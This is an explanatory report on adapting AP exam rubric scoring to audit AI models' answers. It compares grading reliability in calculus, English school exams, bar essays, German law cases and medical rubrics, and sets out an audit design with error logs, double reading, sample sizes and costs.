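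A final-answer check also needs a reliable key, which can be hard to find. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and judged the reference answer to be wrong or physically unsound in 16 of them. With such errors in the key, the check would fail correct solutions and could pass a model that made the same mistake as the question writer.

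### Which check catches which error

The table compares a final-answer check on each part of a question with a record of every rubric point. It leaves out the rubric total, which can't identify any of these errors. Someone has to read the solution line by line to find errors that neither check catches.

| Error | Example | Record of rubric points | Final-answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result after a correct setup | Part B of Sample 1B | Catches it (P4) | Catches it |
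| Right result with a weak justification | Part D of Sample 1B | Catches it (P8) | Misses it |
| Right result with no working | Only "2.778" in part A of Question 1 | Catches it (P1) | Misses it |
| Wrong formula in an acceptable form | Squares instead of rectangles in part B of Question 2 | Gives credit for the formula (P3) but not the result (P4) | Catches it |
| Later result that follows from an earlier mistake | The wrong minimum after g(12) = −18 | Catches only the earlier mistake | Catches both wrong results |
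| False statement that the guideline excuses | An integral of 11.113 given as 2.778 | Misses it | Misses it |
| Right result from an invalid argument | The violin mute | Catches it only if a point covers the faulty step | Misses it |
| False claim that the answer doesn't need | Seven of the 24 flawed physics solutions with right answers | Usually misses it | Misses it |
| Error in the official answer | 16 of the 99 physics questions | Can penalize correct work | Can fail correct work |

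## Does the method suit law, medicine and other written examinations?

Mathematics and physics suit AP-style scoring in ways that other subjects may not. Five features of an exam seem to decide whether the method will transfer:

- The question has a result that someone can check, such as t = 11.442.
- There are few valid ways to reach that result, so a guideline can list them.
- The steps are separable, meaning that a reader can judge one without judging the whole answer.
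- Experts agree on what deserves credit.
- Points can represent the cost of an error, so a worse mistake loses more of them and good work elsewhere can't make up for a disastrous one.

Some of these features matter more than others. Without a checkable result, an auditor can still examine the steps. If a question can be answered in many valid ways, a lost point is weak evidence of a mistake until an expert has reviewed the answer. Disagreement among experts is the hardest problem to work around, because whether a step is judged correct then depends on the grader. Even AP Calculus has only the first four features, since carried-forward credit can give a student nearly full marks despite a wrong answer.

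### School exams in England

Some of the best public data on expert agreement come from GCSEs and A-levels, the exams that students in England usually take at 16 and 18. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) explains that senior examiners choose some real answers before marking starts and agree on a mark for each. Exam boards then mix these answers, called seeds, into the examiners' on-screen work without telling them which answers are seeds. An examiner whose marks are too far from the agreed ones may have to stop marking and retrain.

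Each seed also shows how far an ordinary examiner's mark is from the "definitive" one. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2018), a report for the exam regulator Ofqual, used 16.4 million marking records from summer 2017, nearly all of them from seeds. It estimated the probability that a candidate receives the definitive grade, the one the senior examiners' marks would produce. This probability ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. For every qualification, the probability of receiving a grade within one of the definitive grade was above 0.95.

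In *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, Sherwood read the typical value for each subject from a chart in the report. The values combine GCSEs, A-levels and AS levels (a shorter qualification), so they don't describe A-levels alone.

| Subject | Chance of the definitive grade |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 96% |
| Economics | 74% |
| History | 56% |

Sherwood weighted each subject by its number of candidates and concluded that about a quarter of all grades are wrong. "Wrong" is too strong, because an answer can have more than one legitimate mark, but Rhead and colleagues had only one definitive mark for each seed. Sherwood accepts that equally qualified examiners can give different marks, but argues that a grade is unreliable if another examiner's marking would have changed it, which is a fair complaint about exams that decide university places.

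Sherwood also describes the study as blind double-marking of exams. An examiner replied in the comments that the data came from seeds within scripts, not from re-marked scripts. Rhead and colleagues estimated the error in a candidate's total by combining the errors on individual questions, which they assumed to be independent.

The probability of a definitive grade also depends on how wide the grades are. If candidates' marks are spread evenly across a grade with a boundary on each side, and examiners are neither too strict nor too lenient on average, the probability is roughly:

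P ≈ 1 − 0.8 × (standard deviation of the marking error / width of the grade)

If marking errors have a standard deviation of two marks, the chance that a script receives the correct grade is 84% when the grade is ten marks wide and 68% when it is five, even though the examiners are equally accurate. The gap in this chance between mathematics and history could therefore come partly from how wide their grades are.

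Agreement on single questions avoids this problem and is closer to what an auditor needs. In Ofqual's earlier data, examiners had a 95% chance of agreeing with the definitive mark on a physics question but only 50% on an English one, according to Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade*. Part of that difference is probably because English questions carry more marks. On six-mark questions in seven subjects, Rhead and colleagues found that exact agreement rates were broadly within the 46% to 75% range found in international studies, with geography near the bottom.

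These figures support using AP-style scoring in mathematics and most of physics. In history and English, an auditor who relied on one examiner would often reach a different conclusion with another.

### US bar essays

To qualify as lawyers, most law graduates in the United States take a bar exam that includes written answers. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) prepares the grading materials for two widely used written tests and trains the graders, but each state or other jurisdiction grades its own candidates. Gundersen's *It's All Relative* explains the relative grading that NCBE teaches, in which graders rank answers against each other.

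The Bar Examiner's *13 Best Practices for Grading Essays and Performance Tests* describes graders sorting answers into piles. One pile might hold answers that cover the first two legal issues well but reach the wrong conclusion on the third. The Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel uses a scale from 1 to 6 on which a 6 is simply better than a 5. Its graders have guidelines listing what an answer should include, but they score on overall impression as well as the number of elements covered. Colorado doesn't regrade single essays, because it would then have to regrade everyone's.

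Relative grading can work well for choosing among candidates, but it is poorly suited to an audit. If graders spread 100 legally sound answers from strong AI models across the whole scale, some will get a 1. If all 100 answers contain a serious legal error, the best-written one may still get a 6. The same answer could also get a 5 in one batch and a 3 in another.

The piles are more useful to an auditor than the scores, because "right on two issues, wrong on the third" is close to what the auditor wants to know, and a score of 4 doesn't show it. The auditor could keep the grader's notes on each issue and ignore the rank.

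The new NextGen bar exam should be easier to adapt. According to The Bar Examiner, it replaces relative grading with an absolute rubric that applies in every jurisdiction. Graders must pass a short calibration before they start on each question, and there is a process for resolving differences between two graders. These procedures resemble those of an AP Reading, but they don't make legal questions any easier to agree on.

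### German case solutions

The written part of Germany's state law exams consists largely of cases. Candidates receive a set of facts and write a full legal opinion. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, describe its standard form, in which the candidate takes each legal requirement through four steps:

1. State the legal rule to be examined.
2. Define what the rule requires.
3. Apply the definition to the facts of the case, which German lawyers call subsumption.
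4. State the result.

In one practice case, a city council banned feeding pigeons without putting the ban on the meeting's agenda. A resident who was ordered to stop feeding them sued. To analyze the missing agenda item, a candidate would state the rule on agendas, define what it requires, compare this with what the council did, and conclude whether the mistake affects the ban. That conclusion helps determine whether the order is lawful.

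The steps in a legal opinion are about as separable as those in a calculus solution, and readers can see which one is missing. The result is harder to check, because lawyers may defend different answers to the same question. A candidate should choose one view, give reasons for it and apply it consistently in the rest of the opinion. A later step can therefore differ from the sample solution and still be correct, and a grader has to distinguish such a step from one that follows from a mistake.

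German law exams are graded from 0 to 18, with 4 as the pass mark, and grades above 15 are rare. About 30% of candidates fail the first state exam. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders scored the same 15 beginners' exams. The highest and lowest grades for each exam were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42% of grades were within one point of the exam's mean.

The gap of 6.47 points overstates typical disagreement because it is between the most extreme of 23 graders, who will usually be far apart. If the grades for each answer follow a normal distribution, both figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.7 or 1.8 points. Two graders chosen at random would then differ by about two points on average, which could still decide whether a candidate passes.

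### Can an AI grade German law exams?

*GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as graders of students' answers to two cases. Sixteen students answered the pigeon case under exam conditions, with five hours and only the law books. The other was a criminal law case about a traffic accident, a false confession and a police search, for which 71 students wrote take-home answers over several months. Each model graded every answer three times with each of four prompts.

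GPT-5 did best. The table shows how closely it agreed with the human grades, measured by quadratic weighted kappa.

| What GPT-5 had besides the case and the answer | Public law (pigeons) | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal instructions | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Detailed instructions and a sample solution | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Detailed instructions and a rubric | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| All of these | 0.91 | 0.60 |

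The rubric helped GPT-5 more than the sample solution did, even though the solution was more detailed. Al Zubaer and colleagues think this is because a rubric shows how much each part is worth. They also summarize a study by Cope and colleagues of 205 answers from four US law school exams. In that study, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the professors' grades reached 0.93 with a detailed rubric and 0.80 without guidance.

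More information didn't help every model. In public law, GPT-5.1, a later version, fell from 0.60 with minimal instructions to 0.36 with all the information. An auditor therefore can't assume that a newer model will grade as well as the one it replaces.

The 0.91 equals the agreement that Al Zubaer and colleagues report between human graders. But it rests on 16 answers to one case, and it conceals many differences in the actual grades:

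| GPT-5's grade, with all the information | Public law | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the human grade | 29% | 12% |
| One point off | 38% | 30% |
| Two or more points off | 33% | 58% |

In public law, GPT-5 graded higher than the instructor 60% of the time and lower only 10% of the time. Kappa was still high because the students' grades ranged from 1 to 15, and quadratic weighting gives little weight to small differences on such a wide scale.

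Al Zubaer and colleagues attribute the lower agreement in criminal law mainly to longer and more open-ended answers, which averaged about 6,600 words compared with 1,500 in public law. But the human grading also differed. The instructor who designed the public law exam wrote its rubric and graded the answers. In criminal law, research assistants graded the answers, and a legal expert later wrote a rubric for the AI graders. There is also no figure for how closely human graders agreed on the criminal law answers. If they agreed only moderately, 0.60 could be close to the best any grader could achieve.

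*GradeLegal* compares final grades, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 and the human graders gave credit for the same parts of an answer. It also uses students' answers, so it provides little evidence of how well GPT-5 would grade answers from strong AI models.

### AI answers to German cases

Nagl and colleagues come closer to an audit because they had people grade AI answers. They wrote 15 new cases and collected solutions from 12 models in May 2026. Participants, most of them law students, graduates or legal trainees, also solved the cases within two hours, with or without AI assistance.

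For each case, three graders scored one unaided human solution, one AI-assisted solution and one AI solution, without knowing which was which. The case's author provided a fourth review, knowing the source of each solution. The blind graders had about as much legal training as candidates for the first state exam, so they weren't law professors or experienced examiners.

The unaided solutions averaged 51 out of 100 and the AI-assisted ones 65. The AI solutions averaged 52, but scores varied widely by model. Six solutions from Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 65, while two from Llama 4 averaged 20. Only one or two solutions per model were graded, which is too few to rank the strongest models by their human scores.

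The blind graders also disagreed a great deal. The highest and lowest of their three scores for a solution were 23.9 points apart on average, or 5.2 points on the 18-point scale. Nagl and colleagues describe this as comparable to Hufeld's 6.47, but Hufeld had 23 graders, and three equally consistent graders should have a much smaller gap. If we again assume that grades are normally distributed, a gap of 5.2 implies a standard deviation of about 3.1 points, nearly twice that in Hufeld's experiment.

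The average of the three graders' scores still had an intraclass correlation of 0.84, which corresponds to about 0.64 for a single grader. But both figures would be much lower if all the solutions came from strong models.

The rubric has ten parts, including the correctness of the result (20 points), knowledge of legal doctrine (15), subsumption, or applying the law to the facts (15), and the identification of issues (10). Each part is scored for the whole solution, so a low subsumption score shows that the writer applied the law badly but not where. A solution with a completely wrong result could still earn 80 points if it lost none on the other parts, far above the 50 needed to pass. A guideline that gave separate points for the agenda issue, the validity of the ban and the lawfulness of the order would be closer to an AP guideline.

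Even these broad scores can reveal different kinds of failure. Nagl and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini score all the solutions, including answers to 581 published cases. Some answers, mostly by the strongest models, were over 2,000 words long but earned no more than half the points for subsumption and depth. Others, mostly by open-weight models, were well organized but argued from the wrong legal rules. In a few, the subsumption was flawed but the decision was right, or the reverse.

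These findings depend on an AI grader, GPT-5.4-mini, that was less accurate on AI work. Its scores correlated with the blind graders' average at 0.76 on human-written solutions but 0.64 on AI solutions. In a test of whether it could replace a human grader, it passed against three of the five graders on human-written solutions and none on AI ones. With only 15 AI solutions, even a fairly good grader might have failed, but the test gives no support for leaving the grading of AI legal work to GPT-5.4-mini.

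AP-style scoring therefore partly suits German case solutions. Their steps are clear, and a rubric improves grading, but graders differ too much to rely on one person's verdict. Points also poorly reflect how serious a legal error is. If a lawyer misses a filing deadline, the client may lose the case, however good the rest of the work is.

### Written answers in medicine

Many medical licensing exams, including the Spanish health exams discussed earlier, are multiple-choice and have no written working to score. The closest large-scale equivalent to AP scoring is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test AI models, not doctors. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians, and it contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 rubric criteria (about ten per conversation), according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

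Each criterion describes something the model's last reply might do, such as give a correct fact or send the user to a doctor. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that a criterion can have a positive or negative value. The grader decides only whether the reply meets it. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a version limited to mental health, reprints the instructions for the AI grader, which considers one criterion at a time. To meet a criterion with several parts, a reply must satisfy all of them, but it needn't include every item in a list of examples. A negative criterion describes something bad, so the grader should mark a good reply as not meeting it.

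The criteria can be judged separately and do not require a single correct reply, but physicians have to agree on whether a reply meets each one. GPT-4.1, the AI grader, agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. If doctors often disagree about a criterion, an AI grader can match their level of agreement and still be a poor guide to whether the reply was safe.

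### Do negative points stop a dangerous error from being offset?

A negative point looks like a solution to the main weakness of AP scoring, which is that readers mostly look for things to reward. Consider a made-up rubric for a reply to someone with chest pain:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services | +10 |
| Explains which symptoms are most worrying | +8 |
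| Asks about current medication | +7 |
| Uses clear language | +5 |
| Recommends a drug that is dangerous with the user's medication | −10 |

Suppose the score is the sum of the points divided by the 30 positive points available. Reply X meets every criterion, including the negative one, so it scores 20/30, or 67%. Reply Y advises calling an ambulance and explains the symptoms but meets no other criterion, so it scores 18/30, or 60%, which is lower than the dangerous Reply X.

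As in any weighted average, positive points can offset the penalty for a dangerous error. The penalty must be at least as large as all the positive points combined to ensure that no reply with the error can outscore a safe one.

Negative points don't even change the ranking. If the rubric gave 10 points for avoiding the dangerous drug instead of deducting 10 for recommending it, X would have 30 points and Y would have 28. Both scores would rise by 10, because Y would earn 10 points for avoiding the drug and X would no longer lose 10 for recommending it.

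A negative criterion gives the grader a reason to look for the error. AP readers can give full credit to an answer containing a false statement that the guideline tells them to ignore, whereas a HealthBench grader has to decide whether the reply contains each harmful statement on the list. This works only for dangers that the physicians thought of in advance. If a reply recommends a dangerous drug that isn't on the list, the grader may have no criterion for deducting points.

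An auditor can learn more from knowing which negative criteria an answer met than from the points it lost for them. "Recommended a dangerous drug" is a clear finding because it identifies the error, which can't be worked out from a score of 67%.

### Other medical rubrics

One alternative to adding up points is a scale on which each level includes all the requirements of the levels below. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) uses such a scale to rate conversations between patients and AI health assistants. Its rubric for communication quality gives the lowest score, "Fail", when poor communication leaves critical health questions inadequately answered, even if the tone is pleasant. But one score for the whole conversation doesn't show which reply was at fault.

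The same rubric gives a 4 to conversations that are too short to assess and a 5 only to those that demonstrate quality. An auditor who saw only the 4s couldn't tell an assistant that had communicated well from one that had barely been tested, so the rubric needs a separate label for "not assessed".

*HealthBench Professional*, OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, including advice on patient care, documentation and medical research. Three or more physicians write and revise the rubric for each example over three phases. This should remove unclear criteria, but their consensus doesn't show how closely other physicians would agree when applying the rubric.

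GPT-5.4 outscored physicians who had unlimited time and internet access, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports. OpenAI chose the examples partly because they were difficult for its models, so the scores probably understate how well those models handle ordinary requests. The result is good evidence that GPT-5.4's replies meet more of the physicians' criteria than doctors' replies do, but weaker evidence about rare dangerous errors.

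### Which exams suit the method?

AP-style scoring should work best for mathematics and physics exams. It can help with German case solutions and open-ended medical answers if an auditor records the decision on each criterion and treats serious errors separately. It is poorly suited to bar essays that are graded against one another.

In the table, only the last column describes what researchers have tested. The other columns are inferences from how each exam works.

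| Examination | Checkable result | Few valid routes | Separable steps | Points can represent cost | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | o1 gave the same score as AP readers on 83% of published student answers |
| AP Physics | Usually | Usually | Usually | Partly | Three physicists typically agreed to within about 3 percentage points on AI models' yearly totals |
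| Mathematics in England | Yes | Usually | Yes | Partly | 96% chance of the definitive grade |
| History in England | No | No | Partly | Partly | 56% chance of the definitive grade |
| US bar essays with relative grading | Sometimes | No | Yes, but the score hides them | No | The closest test is of law school exams, where GPT-5's scores had a correlation of up to 0.93 with professors' grades |
| German case solutions | Sometimes | No | Yes | No | Beginners' exams imply a typical gap of about two points out of 18 between graders; graders of AI and human solutions in *BenGER* disagreed more |
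| Open-ended medical answers | Sometimes | No | Yes, as separate criteria | No | GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as they agreed with each other |
| Multiple-choice medical exams | Yes | Not visible | No written steps | No | The best model configuration chose the right answer on 94.8% of questions in the Spanish exams |

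## How should an audit based on AP scoring be designed?

Suppose an engineering company wants a model to do routine calculus for its reports, and nobody there will redo the working. The company needs to know how often the model makes harmful mistakes and what kinds of question cause them. An audit for this purpose could keep much of the AP method, but it would need more readings and more records:

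1. **Write new questions.** AP committees already do this every year. The change is that the auditor never publishes the questions or guidelines, because a model might train on them.
2. **Revise the guideline on AI answers.** Senior AP readers revise theirs after trying it on student answers. The auditor's senior readers use answers from several other models, so that the guideline covers methods students rarely try but doesn't favor the model under audit. If a reader later finds a valid method that it omits, the auditor adds the method and rescores any earlier answers it affects.
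3. **Define critical errors before anyone reads an answer.** AP has no equivalent. A critical error is a mistake serious enough to make the whole answer unsafe to rely on, whatever else it gets right. In the invasive plant question, a wrong time for the peak would be critical for this company, but a missing unit might not be.
4. **Calibrate the readers.** As at the Reading, they score answers with agreed scores, and those who miss the standard leave. But AP readers learn one question each, while the auditor's readers will see hundreds. They have to practice general decisions, such as how to treat a skipped step.
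5. **Have two people read each answer independently.** AP normally pays for one reading and hides the student's name. The auditor pays for two and hides the model's name. Each reader logs errors line by line before opening the guideline to award points, because knowing the right answer can make subtle errors easier to overlook.
6. **Bring in a third reader to settle differences.** The auditor keeps the first two readers' original decisions.
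7. **Check the final answers separately.** Carried-forward credit still counts toward the rubric points, but it has no effect on this check.
8. **Keep a log of every error.** AP readers ignore mistakes that the guideline pardons, but the auditor's readers record them. Each entry gives the line, whether the error is new or inherited, and whether it changed a result. Skipped steps get their own label.
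9. **Fail any answer that contains a critical error.** The student who wrote g(12) = −18 could earn eight of nine points. An AI answer with the same wrong minimum would fail, and the auditor would still publish its points.

Hiding the model's name achieves little if every answer comes from the same model. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) warns of halo effects, in which a reader's opinion of one answer influences how they score the same person's other answers. Auditing several models together and mixing their answers would reduce this risk.

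The order of the answers matters too. An AP reader wrote in Inside Higher Ed that they had probably scored one essay a point too high, then gave the next essay an even higher score because it read better. Each reader should therefore get the answers in a different random order, so that the same answer doesn't always follow a weak one.

### Choosing readers and wording the guideline

The auditor should choose readers by how well they do in calibration. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) examined 1,329 people who scored short English answers in US school tests. Their results on the qualifying sets predicted their later accuracy, but experience and education did not. All of them had college degrees, so this doesn't mean that people of any background could check calculus.

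Those qualifying sets had only ten answers each, which is too few to measure a reader well. A set with 40 planted errors would give a better, though still rough, estimate. A reader who found 32 of them would have an estimated detection rate of 80%, with a 95% interval from about 64% to 91%.

Small changes in a rubric's wording can also improve rater agreement. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes a rubric that asked for a "thorough and accurate explanation" with two details that "clearly support" the argument. The revised version asked for the required concept and two supporting details. Changes of this kind improved agreement by up to 30%. A calculus guideline could similarly replace "adequate justification" with a list of acceptable arguments.

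### What two readers still miss

If each reader misses 20% of errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. But people with the same training may have the same blind spots. Suppose that no reader would notice 10% of the errors, and that each reader misses a random 11% of the rest. Each still misses about 20% overall, but together they miss 11%:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11² ≈ 0.11

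Adding a third full reading would cut the 4% to 0.8%, but it would cut the 11% only to about 10%.

An auditor would also need a third reader's opinion on any disputed rubric point and any error that only one reader logged. Two large US testing programs, TOEFL and Praxis, bring in a third rater when two scores differ by at least two points, according to *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011).

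When only one of the first two readers reports an error, the third reader should see the claimed error, without the name of the person who reported it, and decide whether it is real. Suppose instead that the third reader starts afresh and the majority decides. If each reader independently misses a fifth of errors, the first two both miss 4%, and exactly one of them catches 32%. The third reader misses a fifth of that 32%, or 6.4%, so the audit misses 10.4% of errors in total, more than twice as many as the first two readers both missed.

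The overlap between two readers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. If each finds 80 errors and 64 are the same, the estimated total is 80 × 80 / 64 = 100. Together they found 96, so both missed about four. This method assumes that the readers miss errors independently. In the blind-spot example, with 100 real errors, the readers would find about 71 of the same errors and the estimate would be 90, which leaves out the ten errors that no reader can see.

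### Benchmark answers

The benchmark essays in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* could help with this problem. Experienced readers had scored these essays before the Reading. The researchers gave copies to many readers and recorded when each reader started and finished each packet. They were looking for drift, which is a change over time in a reader's severity, accuracy or use of the scale.

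Myford found that some readers drifted while scoring the 2002 AP exam. It is less clear how reliably benchmarks detect such drift. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT) using a Rasch multi-faceted rating*, tested detection methods on simulated scores. The methods were useful for detecting several kinds of drift, particularly when the changes were moderate or large. They were more likely than not to detect practice and fatigue effects only when those effects were very large. Park reports a criticism that these simulations were unrealistic because each included only one kind of drift.

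Two people already read every answer in an audit, so the auditor can compare readers without benchmarks. Benchmarks are better used to test whether readers catch errors that experts have planted. This can reveal the kinds of error that readers all tend to miss, provided the experts don't miss them too.

ETS's guide describes one program in which about every 20th answer was a benchmark, and another, with less frequent scoring, in which every tenth was. An audit is more like the second program. With six readers and 300 answers, each reader would score 100 answers and ten benchmarks. If each benchmark contained two planted errors, a reader would see ten planted errors in each half. A reader whose miss rate rose from 20% to 40% would miss about two in the first half and four in the second, which could easily be chance. If all six readers declined this much, total misses would rise from 12 of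 60 to 24 of 60, which is unlikely to be chance. An audit of this size can therefore detect a large decline in the group but not in one reader.

Daily variation in individual readers may be a bigger problem than group drift. In the study of 1,329 scorers, the group's accuracy did not change over time, but individuals' accuracy varied significantly from day to day. An auditor can reduce the effect of this variation by pairing each reader with a different partner from one answer to the next.

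### Adjusting scores for severity

The other tool from AP research is statistical adjustment. Longford (1993), in *Reliability of Essay Rating and Score Adjustment*, treats a score as the sum of the essay's true score, the reader's severity and the reader's inconsistency, then estimates how much each contributes to the variation. If readers get random answers, a simplified estimate of one reader's severity is:

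severity = gap × R / (R + (A + E)/n)

The gap is how far the reader's average falls below everyone's average, and n is the number of answers the reader scored. As before, A is the variance from real differences between answers (6), R is the variance from severity (0.5) and E is the variance from inconsistency (1.5). If a reader's average is 0.6 points low after 100 answers, the estimated severity is 0.52 points. After ten answers, the same gap gives an estimate of only 0.24, because with so few answers the reader may have received weaker ones.

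Longford (1994) found that such adjustments would change many students' AP grades in three subjects, but this doesn't show that every new grade would be more accurate. *Adjustment for Reader Rating Behavior in the Test of Written English* (Longford, 1996) provides stronger evidence. In that study, adjustment reduced the average squared error for all essays except those scored by readers with small workloads, so it may not improve accuracy in the many audits where workloads will be small.

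Adjustments also go out of date. Park describes a study by Harik and colleagues of a clinical skills exam, in which corrections for severity worked within a period of one or two months. Corrections based on estimates five or six months old were ineffective and could do harm.

The main limitation of adjusting for reader severity in an audit is that a rubric point is either 0 or 1. Adding 0.52 to a severe reader's totals can make a comparison of two models fairer, but it can't show whether step 4 was wrong. If every reader scores the same number of answers from each model, differences in severity largely cancel out. An auditor should therefore adjust only average scores, and only when readers haven't scored equal numbers of answers from each model.

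### How many answers are enough?

If the readers find no critical errors in 300 independent answers, the auditor can rule out only critical error rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 1.0%. If two readers together miss 11% of critical errors, the limit rises to 1.1%, so sample size matters more here than the readers' mistakes.

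Repeated answers to the same question may not be independent. Suppose an auditor collects 300 answers by asking 50 questions six times each. If the model either always succeeds or always fails on each question, the audit has only 50 independent observations, and the limit rises from 1% to 5.8%. The safest design uses 300 different questions, as many as in 50 AP Calculus exams. The questions must also resemble the company's work, since the 1% limit applies only to questions of the same kind.

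### How many hours would it take?

AP scoring is fast because each reader applies one guideline hundreds of times. Figures in *Chief Reader Report on Student Responses* (Price, 2024) imply that English Literature readers scored an average of about 640 essays each, or one every four and a half minutes if scoring took 48 hours. The auditor's readers would face a new guideline with every question and have to check every line, so 30 minutes per answer is a more realistic assumption.

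| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Two readings of 300 answers | 30 minutes each | 300 |
| Benchmark answers | 60 readings of 30 minutes | 30 |
| Third reader | 120 answers, 20 minutes each | 40 |
| Calibration | Six readers, eight hours each | 48 |
| **Reader hours** | | **418** |
| Writing and testing questions and guidelines | 300 questions, three hours each | 900 |
| **All hours** | | **1,318** |

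At the $30 an hour that ETS pays AP readers, the readers' time would cost about $12,500 and the whole audit about $40,000. At $100 an hour, the whole audit would cost about $132,000. These estimates depend heavily on how difficult the questions are. Labeling 300 solutions would take at least 750 hours at the pace of the experts in *Hard2Verify*.

Preparing the questions takes more than twice as long as reading the answers, but the auditor can use the same questions for several models. Auditing five at once would take about 2,800 hours, or 560 per model.

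### A sample report

The figures below are invented. They describe one model's answers to 300 nine-point questions, each with four method points, four answer points and one justification point.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Model and conditions | Model X, December 2026, no tools, one answer per question |
| Method points | 1,188 of 1,200 (99%) |
| Answer points | 1,182 of 1,200 (98.5%) |
| Justification points | 264 of 300 (88%) |
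| Final-answer check | 1,191 of 1,200 results right; all four right in 293 of 300 answers |
| Answers with a critical error | 6 of 300 (2.0%, 95% interval 0.7% to 4.3%); four had a wrong result and two had an invalid argument for a right one |
| Location of critical errors | Five in the 40 questions on related rates, one in the other 260 |
| Errors that cost no points | 31, in 27 answers |
| Agreement before the third reader | Same decision on 2,619 of 2,700 points (97%); both denied 40 and one denied 81; kappa 0.48 |
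| Agreement on critical errors | Both readers reported four of the six |
| Planted errors | Individual readers missed 22 of 120 (18%); both readers missed 5 of 60 (8%) |
| Drift | Readers missed 10 of 60 planted errors in the first half and 12 of 60 in the second |

The report gives no single total, because an overall score of 97.6% would hide the six unsafe answers. The company would learn more from seeing which topics the critical errors were in. It might use the model for most of its calculus but have an engineer check every problem on related rates (how fast one quantity changes as another does). Because the auditor noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, they should use a second set of related-rates questions to test whether it holds.

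Both readers missed the same 8% of the planted errors. If their misses were independent, that overlap would have been about 3%. With only 60 planted errors, the difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason to suspect that the readers share a blind spot.

### Would a cheaper design do?

More than 1,300 hours is too much for auditing a homework helper, and the developer may replace the model before the audit ends. Having an AI grader score everything first could save time. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* that this also takes less preparation than older scoring software, which relied on handcrafted features.

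If the grader fails 30 of the 300 answers, two people read all 30, plus a random 60 of the 270 that passed. On the same assumptions as before, this takes about 159 reader hours instead of 418, or 62% fewer. But someone still has to prepare the questions, so the total falls by only 20%.

The cheaper audit also supports a weaker conclusion. If people find no critical errors in the 90 answers they read, the error rate could still be as high as 4.9% among the answers the grader passed, or 4.4% overall. The auditor can lower this upper limit only by relying on the grader. The best grader in *QEDBench* caught 62% of flawed proofs. If this grader catches the same share of critical errors, the overall limit falls to about 1.4%. If it tends to miss the same errors that the model makes, 1.4% is too low.

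Checking a selected sample can also make the grader look worse than it is. Suppose people fail 15 of the 30 answers that the grader failed and three of the 60 that it passed:

| | Only the 90 answers people read | Weighted to all 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed by the AI grader | 33% | 10% |
| Failed by people | 20% | 9.5% |
| Same decision | 80% | 90.5% |

In the sample, the grader seems much stricter than people, but only because the auditor deliberately included so many answers the grader had failed. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) show in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that ignoring this kind of selection can make scorers look stricter or more lenient than they are. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* finds that weighting corrects the expected result, but the usual significance tests may still be unreliable.

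The auditor should use the human checks to estimate the grader's error rate, not just to correct the scores of the answers people read. Measurement Incorporated's *The Quest for Consistency* warns that resolving disagreements can be unfair when only some answers get a second reading. In an audit, the model whose answers people checked more often would get more of its scores corrected.

The full design is worth the extra 259 reader hours for a first audit, or for any use in which a 1% rate of critical errors would matter. The design with fewer reader hours suits later versions of the same model, once the auditor knows how often the grader misses critical errors. The full audit alone can't establish that rate, because a grader that caught all six critical errors in the sample report could still have a true miss rate of up to 39%. The auditor would also have to test the grader on the planted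 errors.
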